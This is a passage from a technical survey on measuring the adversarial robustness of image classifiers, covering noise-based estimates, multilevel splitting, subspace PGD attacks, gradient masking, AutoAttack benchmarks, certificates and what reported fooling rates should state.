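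However, the results at ten times the length do not match the flat-boundary bound. Under the bound, 2,000 draws for CIFAR-10 have at most a 0.02% chance of including a success, yet noise succeeded on 40.6% of the images. The mismatch may arise because the attack's perturbations were longer than necessary. If the distance to the boundary were half the length of the attack's perturbation, about 0.3% of draws would cross the boundary, and 2,000 draws would almost certainly include a success. Curved boundaries or pixel limits could also contribute. The comparison is therefore good evidence that noise misses small perturbations, but not that the formula predicts how often it misses them.

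In CIFAR-10 experiments by Sutton and colleagues, even adding a lot of noise to the training images hardly reduced the success of attacks, and it caused a large drop in accuracy.

### When the noise rate itself matters

Random noise is the right test when the danger is a faulty sensor or poor light instead of an attacker. The test estimates the probability p that noise changes the classifier's label for a given image, and p may have to be extremely small. With N independent draws, the standard error relative to p is √((1 − p)/(pN)). For small p, this is about 1/√(pN), where pN is the expected number of label changes. A relative error of 10% therefore requires about 100 expected label changes. If p is one in a million, a single image needs about 100 million draws.

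A test with no flips only puts an upper bound on p. The probability of seeing no flips in N draws is (1 − p)^N, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. Zero flips in 10,000 draws therefore show, with 95% confidence, that p is below about 0.03%. Showing that p is below one in a million at the same confidence requires about three million draws without a flip.

*Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023) points out that an average over many images is easier to estimate because a few fragile images dominate it. If 999 images each have a flip probability of one in a billion and one has a flip probability of 1%, the average is about one in 100,000. Practically all of it comes from that one image, so the average reveals little about the other 999.

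### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches much smaller probabilities by breaking a rare event into a chain of common ones. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted this method, which dates from 1951, to neural networks. They track the highest score of any rival label minus the score of the original label. This lead is negative for the clean image and reaches zero when the label changes. The procedure is as follows:

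1. Draw N noisy copies of the image and compute the lead for each.
2. Set a level that the best 10% of copies reach.
3. Discard the other copies and duplicate the survivors at random until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by many small random steps, chosen so that the copies keep the original noise distribution, and reject any step that takes a copy below the level.
5. Repeat from step 2 with a higher level each time, until the level reaches zero.

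The estimate of p is the product of the shares of copies that reach each level. For example, if four levels each keep 10% of the copies and 30% of the last set have changed label, the estimate is 0.1⁴ × 0.3, or 3 in 100,000. If no perturbation in the permitted range changes the label, the level never reaches zero. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report an estimate of zero.

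The number of evaluations grows with the number of levels, and so with the logarithm of 1/p rather than with 1/p. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 copies and 1,000 steps per level in one experiment, or ten million evaluations of the network for each round of moves. At p = 10⁻⁶, this comes to about 50 million evaluations, half the 100 million that plain sampling needs. At p = 10⁻¹², it comes to about 110 million, while plain sampling would need 100 trillion.

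That experiment used a network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves whether a violation exists, had already shown that 172 of 500 properties of this network could be violated and 328 could not. Splitting classified all 500 correctly. Plain sampling with ten billion draws missed 8 of the 172 and took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting.

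Webb and colleagues could check the estimates on MNIST and CIFAR-10 only where flips were common enough for plain sampling, and there the two methods agreed closely. CIFAR-10, with about four times as many input values, needed more steps per level than MNIST for similar accuracy. The duplicates start out identical, so if the steps do not move them far enough, the N copies contain much less information than N independent samples, and the estimate can be biased.

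### A version with an error guarantee

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant that removes only the worst copy at each step and replaces it with a moved duplicate of another. Each removal multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/N. If every replacement were an independent draw above the current level, the number of removals before all copies have changed label would follow a Poisson distribution with mean N·log(1/p), where log is the natural logarithm.

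This makes it possible to test whether p is below a critical value. The test sets a maximum number of removals such that, if p is above the critical value, the procedure reaches the maximum without finishing at most 1% of the time. It certifies the image if the procedure reaches the maximum without finishing. For a critical value of 10⁻³⁰, two copies and at most 167 removals are enough. With 40 evaluations for each replacement, that is fewer than 7,000 evaluations.

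Two copies are enough for a test but too few for an estimate. At p = 10⁻⁶, the procedure would make about 28 removals on average, each of which halves the estimate, so a typical result would be around 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 200 times too low. The mean over many runs would still be correct because a few runs give far higher values. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take about 1,400 copies and 19,000 removals. At 40 evaluations per removal, the total is 760,000, still far fewer than 100 million.

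The guarantee depends on the replacements being nearly independent, which a finite number of steps only approximates. It also allows violations with a probability below the critical value. Tit and colleagues tested 225 combinations of network and safety property from a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. With a critical value of 10⁻⁵⁰, their method certified every case that a formal verifier had certified, and nine that it had rejected. Ten repetitions gave the same decisions, so the cause was not bad luck in a single run, and they concluded that the critical value was still too high.

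Another test used 100 ImageNet photographs that ResNet50 classified correctly, with a critical value of 10⁻¹⁵. When noise changed each pixel value by up to 0.02, the method certified 81% of the photographs, using about 1,500 evaluations for each. This share has binomial error because it comes from only 100 photographs. Its Wilson interval runs from 72% to 87%, however precise the test is for each photograph.

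### Where splitting fails

In 2023, Tit and colleagues found that the procedure of Webb and colleagues often gives estimates that are too low. For one MNIST image, the reference probability was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, and the procedure came close to it only with at least 500 steps per level. For an ImageNet photograph and a ResNet18 network, the procedure returned zero, although the reference was 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The comparison used at most 1,024 copies, while Webb and colleagues had used 10,000 in most of their experiments, so some of these failures might disappear with more copies. The reference values are also estimates, from long runs of the method that Tit and colleagues propose.

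That method replaces the hard levels with a gradually increasing penalty on copies that are still far from changing label, and uses the network's gradient to move the copies towards the boundary. On the MNIST image, about five to ten rounds of moves per stage were enough, and the results varied much less between runs. Tit and colleagues count each gradient as two evaluations, so the comparison includes the extra computation. The method needs access to gradients and, unlike the 2021 test, has no error guarantee for a finite number of copies.

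An estimate of zero from any of these methods means only that flips are too rare for the method to detect. Webb and colleagues warn that their approach may not suit settings with an effective adversary, because the perturbations that change the label may have a total probability below the stopping threshold, or even exactly zero. An image can therefore pass a noise test at 10⁻¹⁵ and still count as fooled in FR(V; ε), which requires only one successful perturbation.

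## Errors from attacks that miss an existing perturbation

A successful attack proves that a fooling perturbation exists. An attack can fail either because no such perturbation exists or because the search missed it, and the recorded result is the same in both cases. Testing more images narrows the interval around the measured fooling rate but does not correct for missed perturbations.

When an attack fails, it is hard to tell whether no perturbation exists or the attack missed one. In a ReLU network, each unit is either on or off, and while no unit switches, the score is linear and the search is easy. But if 100 units can switch within the budget, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ on/off patterns, or about 10³⁰. The general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case, and computing the true rate requires an answer for every image. Researchers therefore run an attack that usually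 works and count its successes, which gives a lower bound on the true rate.

If the true rate is 60% and the attack finds an existing perturbation 80% of the time, the measured rate will be about 48%. With 10,000 images, the 95% interval runs from 47% to 49%, and more images only narrow it around the wrong value. Missed perturbations also distort comparisons. If a defence leaves every fooling perturbation in place but lowers the attack's success at finding them from 80% to 50%, the measured rate drops from 48% to 30%, although the true rate is still 60%.

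### Gradient descent inside a subspace

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). To confine it to a subspace V, Godfrey and colleagues used a matrix U with d rows and k columns, where the columns are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span V. The attacker adjusts a list z of k numbers, and the perturbation is Uz. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start at z = 0, the unperturbed image.
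2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to z. The loss is the cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true label. The gradient is Uᵀ times the ordinary pixel gradient, which is that gradient's projection onto V, written in V's own coordinates.
3. Under ℓ2, divide the gradient by its length. Under ℓ∞, keep only the sign of each entry.
4. Multiply the result by the step size η and add it to z.
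5. If z is now larger than the budget ε, shrink it to size ε.
6. Clip every pixel of x + Uz to the range from 0 to 1, and convert the remaining change back to V's coordinates with Uᵀ.
7. Repeat from step 2 until the attack has taken T steps, then check the label.

They used T = 16. Several of these choices can make the attack miss perturbations.

The loss in step 2 uses the true label, which suits the error rate under attack. For a label-change rate, the attack should instead move away from the predicted label, because moving a misclassified image further from its true label may not change the prediction. The attack may also enter a fooling region and leave it again, so checking the label only at the end can miss a perturbation that worked.

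Step 5 is exact under ℓ2. Under ℓ∞, the usual rule reduces only the entries that exceed ε, but the formula Godfrey and colleagues print shrinks all entries by the same factor. An entry smaller than the others is therefore reduced at every step too. With a step of 0.115ε, such an entry would go from zero to ε in nine steps under the usual rule, but under the printed rule it would still be 38% short of ε after nine steps.

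### Steps that are too short

Godfrey and colleagues found that with some standard step sizes, the perturbations did not reach the budget ε, so the fooling rate recorded at ε was actually the rate for a smaller budget. To correct this, they chose the step size by treating the attack as a random walk. If T steps each have ℓ2 length η and unrelated directions, they end about η√T from the start, so η should be at least ε/√T. They doubled this value to be safe, which gives η = ε/2 for 16 steps.

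Their step is larger than the one recommended in earlier work on PGD, which divides by T instead of √T. Sixteen steps of ε/16 use the whole budget only if they all point the same way. If their directions were unrelated, they would cover about a quarter of it. In the earlier linear example with d = 784 and k = 28, a quarter of the budget lowers the fooling rate in a typical subspace from 68% to 20%. (A linear classifier would not itself cause this shortfall, because its gradient never turns.)

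Under ℓ∞, each coordinate moves up or down by η at every step. In a random walk, a typical coordinate ends about η√T from its start, and the furthest of k coordinates is about Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k) times as far away, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. Setting the furthest coordinate to ε and doubling again gives

η = 2ε / (√T · Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k)).

For all 150,528 values of a colour photograph, Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/k) is about 4.36 and the step is 0.115ε.

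This correction ensures only that the ℓ∞ norm reaches ε, which requires just one coordinate to move that far. The best ℓ∞ attack on a linear score moves every coordinate by ε, while a typical coordinate in the random walk would stop at about 0.46ε. Godfrey and colleagues call the random-walk assumption "almost certainly quite false". When the gradient keeps its direction, 16 steps take every coordinate to the limit. The attack is therefore most likely to fall short where the gradient changes direction often.

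### Curves that fall

Some of the ℓ1 fooling-rate curves that Godfrey and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet fell at the largest budgets, although the true rate cannot fall as the budget ε grows. With 10,000 images, two independent measurements of the same rate rarely differ by more than about 1.4 percentage points by chance, so a larger drop shows that the attack missed existing perturbations.

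One likely cause is that their attack followed the whole gradient, which spread the budget over all the values. For a linear score, the best ℓ1 perturbation changes only the value with the largest weight. If the 150,528 weights of a linear classifier are normally distributed, following the gradient lowers the score only about 28% as much as the best perturbation of the same ℓ1 norm.

They also tried changing one value per step. This worked about as well at small budgets, did poorly at large ones and failed on ImageNet. They suspect that the attack changed too few values, since 16 steps can change at most 16. Because no pixel value can change by more than 1, such an attack also cannot use an ℓ1 budget above 16.

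A simple fix is to keep the same subspace for each image at every budget and count the image as fooled if the attack succeeded at that budget or any smaller one. This removes the drops, but the measured rates can still be far too low. Any perturbation that works inside V also works for an unrestricted attacker, so if the subspace attack fools an image that the unrestricted attack did not, the unrestricted attack missed a perturbation that exists. The plug-in estimate, which needs no search, can help check both attacks. If it is much higher than the measured rate, the attack is worth checking more closely.

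### Pixel limits in a general subspace

Clipping is harmless in a pixel subspace because it alters only values that the attacker controls. In a uniform subspace, almost every perturbation changes every pixel. Clipping reduces some of these changes but not others, which generally moves the perturbation out of V. Multiplying by Uᵀ returns it to V but can push pixels out of range again.

Clipping can undo the step-size correction. Suppose every pixel of an image is black or white, as is nearly true of an MNIST digit. A typical perturbation pushes about half of the pixels out of range, and clipping removes those changes. If k is much smaller than d, projecting the result back onto V leaves roughly half of the original perturbation, which again pushes about half of the pixels out of range. If an attack clips and projects after every step of length ε/2, its perturbation cannot grow much longer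 than ε/2, because a step from there reaches a length of at most ε, which clipping and projecting halve again.

A uniform subspace may contain no permitted perturbation, in which case a better algorithm would not help. In an image with 600 black pixels, a permitted perturbation cannot darken any of them. By Wendel's theorem, the chance that a random 28-dimensional subspace contains such a perturbation is below 10⁻¹³⁰, and it reaches one half only at 300 dimensions. If the pixel limits are strictly enforced, the average fooling rate for such images is therefore practically zero in small uniform subspaces, however fragile the classifier.

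Dohmatob and colleagues avoid this by leaving the pixel limits out of their theory. An experiment can leave them out too, but then some fooled inputs will not be legitimate images. Clipping only the final result gives a legitimate image, but the clipped perturbation no longer lies in V, so the measured rate is no longer FR(V; ε).

### The cost of drawing a subspace

Godfrey and colleagues used uniform subspaces only on MNIST. For a colour photograph and a subspace with a tenth of the dimensions, the 2.3 billion entries of U take up 9 gigabytes in single precision (four bytes each). Making the columns of U perpendicular takes roughly 7 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations, over a hundred times as many as a 16-step attack on a ResNet-50. An experiment that draws a new subspace for each of 10,000 images would do this 10,000 times. Pixel subspaces avoid this storage and arithmetic, which helps explain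 their use for photographs.

Structured random projections produce subspaces that are close to uniform with less storage and computation. The researcher flips the sign of each input value at random, applies a fixed transform that mixes all the values without changing lengths, such as the discrete cosine transform, and lets the attacker change k randomly chosen entries of the result. Undoing the transform and the sign flips turns these changes into a perturbation of the image. The method requires storing only d signs and k positions, and a fast algorithm applies the transform in a few million operations, while multiplying by U takes 2.3 billion multiplications.

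Structured projections slightly change the distribution of subspaces. The mean squared alignment is still exactly k/d, but the Beta distribution is only an approximation. For the Hadamard transform, whose entries all have the same size, the variance of the squared alignment is about 1 − 1/N times its value for uniform subspaces, where N is the effective number of values in the gradient. The difference is tiny for a gradient spread over thousands of pixels. For the one-pixel classifier, N = 1, so the variance is zero and the alignment is √(k/d) in every structured subspace. The fast Hadamard algorithm requires d to be a power of two, which 150,528 is not, but the cosine transform works for any length. Structured projections do not help with clipping, since their perturbations also spread over the whole image.

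### Gradient masking

Even a well-tuned attack fails if the gradient doesn't point towards the boundary, a problem called gradient masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They defeated six of the seven completely and the seventh partly, within the budgets each was claimed to withstand.

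One of the seven defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, although larger changes can still change the label. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the output but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. For defences that alter the image at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

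The table shows how much the measured rates changed for three defences at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The first two rows give error rates under attack, and the last gives an induced-error rate because it counts only images the network originally classified correctly.

| Defence | Rate under the original attack | Rate under the stronger attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 20% | 70% |
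| PixelDefend, which moves each image towards more typical ones | 54% | 91% |
| Random resizing and padding | 67.2% | 100% |

In the thermometer result, adversarial examples made for a different network caused errors on 33% of images, while the attack with full access to the defended network caused errors on only 20%. An attacker with more information can always do at least as well, so the direct attack must have missed some perturbations that cause errors.

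Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five signs of masked gradients. The other four are that a single-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds perturbations where the gradient attack finds none, a larger budget does not increase success, and an attack with no budget limit leaves some images unfooled. The last sign does not apply to attacks restricted to a subspace. In the earlier example of a ball, for some inputs no perturbation in V crosses the boundary, so even a perfect attack has a fooling rate below 100%.

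Researchers then began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue against this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, because the signs do not cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might be incomplete.

### Attack ensembles

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy is so small that computer arithmetic can round it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large enough constant can cause this without changing any predicted label.

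They replaced the loss with a ratio. If z_y is the score of the true label and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, … are all the scores in descending order, the new loss is

−(z_y − largest other score) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Multiplying every score by the same positive number scales the numerator and denominator equally, so the ratio stays the same. The attack also sets its step size automatically. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at preset points, first after 22% of its steps and then at shorter intervals. If fewer than 75% of recent steps increased the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped improving, it halves the step size and returns to the best point so far.

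The AutoAttack ensemble runs this improved PGD once with the cross-entropy and once with a version of the new loss that targets nine rival labels in turn. It also runs FAB, which searches for the shortest perturbation, and Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as fooled if any of the four attacks succeeds. On one CIFAR-10 defence, the four attacks individually left accuracies of 40%, 32%, 79% and 20%. Together they left 18.5%, while the paper that introduced the defence had reported 52.4%.

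Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on 49 defended networks without random components. It found a lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one, by more than 10 points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. In the worst case, the robust accuracy of an MNIST network fell from 64.25% to zero. Some original figures came from subsets of the test images, so the smallest differences could be due to chance. For the one exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher than that from a PGD attack with 180 restarts of 200 steps each. Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it can still miss perturbations.

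AutoAttack as published searches the whole image space. Projecting the gradients would confine its two PGD attacks to V, but Square Attack perturbs square patches of pixels, and those perturbations do not lie in a general subspace. Both Dohmatob et al. and Godfrey et al. used only PGD in their subspace experiments, so their measured rates have been checked less thoroughly than those of standard benchmarks.

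### Evaluation in 2025 and 2026

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main leaderboard for robust image classifiers. RobustBench restricts entries that only make gradient attacks harder, for example through randomness or an optimisation loop inside the classifier, unless they have provable guarantees. It also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence, especially where AutoAttack raises a warning that it may have overestimated robustness.

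*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) summarised the leaderboard's 186 adversarially trained models, all published by 2024. The last column here converts its averages into induced-error rates.

| Images and budget | Models | Mean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Induced-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 52% |
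| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 36% |

The most robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ had 93.6% accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy, so AutoAttack fooled it on about 20% of the images it classified correctly. This fooling rate is a lower estimate because AutoAttack can miss perturbations that exist.

Many papers run a reduced test to save computation. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (July 2026) applies AutoAttack to 1,024 images, which leaves a sampling margin of up to 3 points. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) uses a quarter of the test images, 40 steps instead of 100, and no FAB. Its accuracies are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. The weaker attack may explain the difference, but so may the choice of images, since accuracy on a random quarter of 10,000 images can differ from accuracy on the full set by up to about 1.7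 points.

PGD is also still commonly used alone. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) used 20 steps of ε/4 with three random starts on small Fashion-MNIST networks, and counted an image as fooled if any start succeeded. If a single start succeeds 30% of the time on some image, at least one of three independent starts succeeds 66% of the time, but if following the gradient fails from every start, adding more doesn't help. The loss levelled off before the last step, and Durgule took this as a sign that 20 steps were enough. This is weak evidence, because Croce and Hein had found that the loss in PGD with a fixed step size tends to level off below the best loss, whatever the step size. Durgule also found that the average loss curves looked alike for networks with substantially different robust accuracies, so the shape of such a curve is a poor guide to the fooling rate.

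How often an attack misses a perturbation also depends on its software implementation. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) compare 102 attacks on nine networks under the same limit on computation. They scored each attack by how closely its robustness curve followed the best result of all the attacks combined, with 100% for a perfect match. Croce and Hein's improved PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. Their benchmark also keeps the best perturbation found during the search, while many libraries return the last. An attack that scores 100% may still miss perturbations, because all 102 attacks may miss the same ones.

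Gradient masking is also still a problem. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with its own testing software, describes evidence that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under certain training settings. It also reports that robustness was overestimated for defences that clean images with a diffusion model, because the tests used faulty gradients and only one random cleaning per image.

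### Upper bounds from certificates

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the label of a given image. Attacks give a lower bound on the fooling rate and certificates give an upper bound, so the difference between the two is the most that the attacks can have underestimated the rate.

Croce and Hein give an example from 2020, an MNIST network trained with such proofs in mind. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, its certified robust accuracy was 93.32% and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%. The error rate under attack is therefore between 6.04% and 6.68%, with only 64 of the 10,000 test images undecided. The original paper had reported 96.38% under its own attack, about 3 points above the certified accuracy. AutoAttack closed nearly four-fifths of that gap, so most of it came from the weaker attack and not from a loose proof. The gap is usually wider on harder tasks.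 Croce and Hein wrote at the time that provable defences could not yet compete with adversarial training on data such as CIFAR-10 at large budgets.

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger networks, but for a different classifier. It takes a base network h and builds a smoothed classifier, which returns the label that h gives most often when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the image. Suppose h gives that label with probability p > ½. Moving the image by a distance r lowers this probability most if h has a flat boundary at a right angle to the move, and it then becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This stays above one half as long as

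r < σΦ⁻¹(p).

No perturbation shorter than the certified ℓ2 distance can change the smoothed label. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, for example, this distance is 0.64.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, and an attacker may still be able to fool h on every image. An attack on h and a certificate for the smoothed classifier therefore bound the fooling rates of two different classifiers. To measure the gap between the attack and certificate bounds, one has to attack the smoothed classifier, which requires averaging gradients over the noise.

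The probability p also has to be estimated from samples. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, one can conclude with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99993, which certifies a distance of 3.8σ. That many samples can't certify a larger distance for any image, even if the boundary is much further away. At this confidence level, up to about ten of 10,000 certificates could be wrong.

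A certificate for the whole space also holds in every subspace, but the resulting bound on FR(V; ε) can be very loose, because the shortest fooling perturbation in a small random subspace is typically much longer than the shortest in the whole space. Adding noise only within V could give a tighter bound. The same formula then certifies perturbations in V, but each V produces a different smoothed classifier, so an average over subspaces would no longer describe a single classifier.

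### What a reported rate must state

Athalye and colleagues ask for specific, testable claims, such as 90% accuracy within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.031 against an attacker with full access. That is enough for a claim about all attacks. A measured rate comes from one particular search, so anyone who wants to reproduce it also needs the following:

- the classifier: its weights, any processing of the image before classification, and any randomness;
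- the images: which ones, how many are in the denominator, and whether they include images that the classifier already got wrong;
- the counting rule: label changes, induced errors or all errors under attack;
- the budget: the norm, the value of ε, the pixel scale and whether pixels must stay in range (8/255 and 0.031 differ by about 1%, and Croce and Hein list them separately);
- the kind of perturbation: random, universal or chosen for each image;
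- the subspace, if there is one: its dimension k, the distribution it comes from, the random seeds, and whether images share it;
- the attack: the loss, starting point, step size, number of steps and restarts, the rule for keeping the best perturbation, and the software library and version;
- the checks: how many perturbations reached the full budget, whether the rate ever fell as ε grew, and whether noise or a transferred attack fooled any image that the main attack missed;
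- the uncertainty: a confidence interval, the number of training runs, and any certified upper bound for the same classifier;
- the outcome for each image, so that others can add the successes of a stronger attack to those already found.
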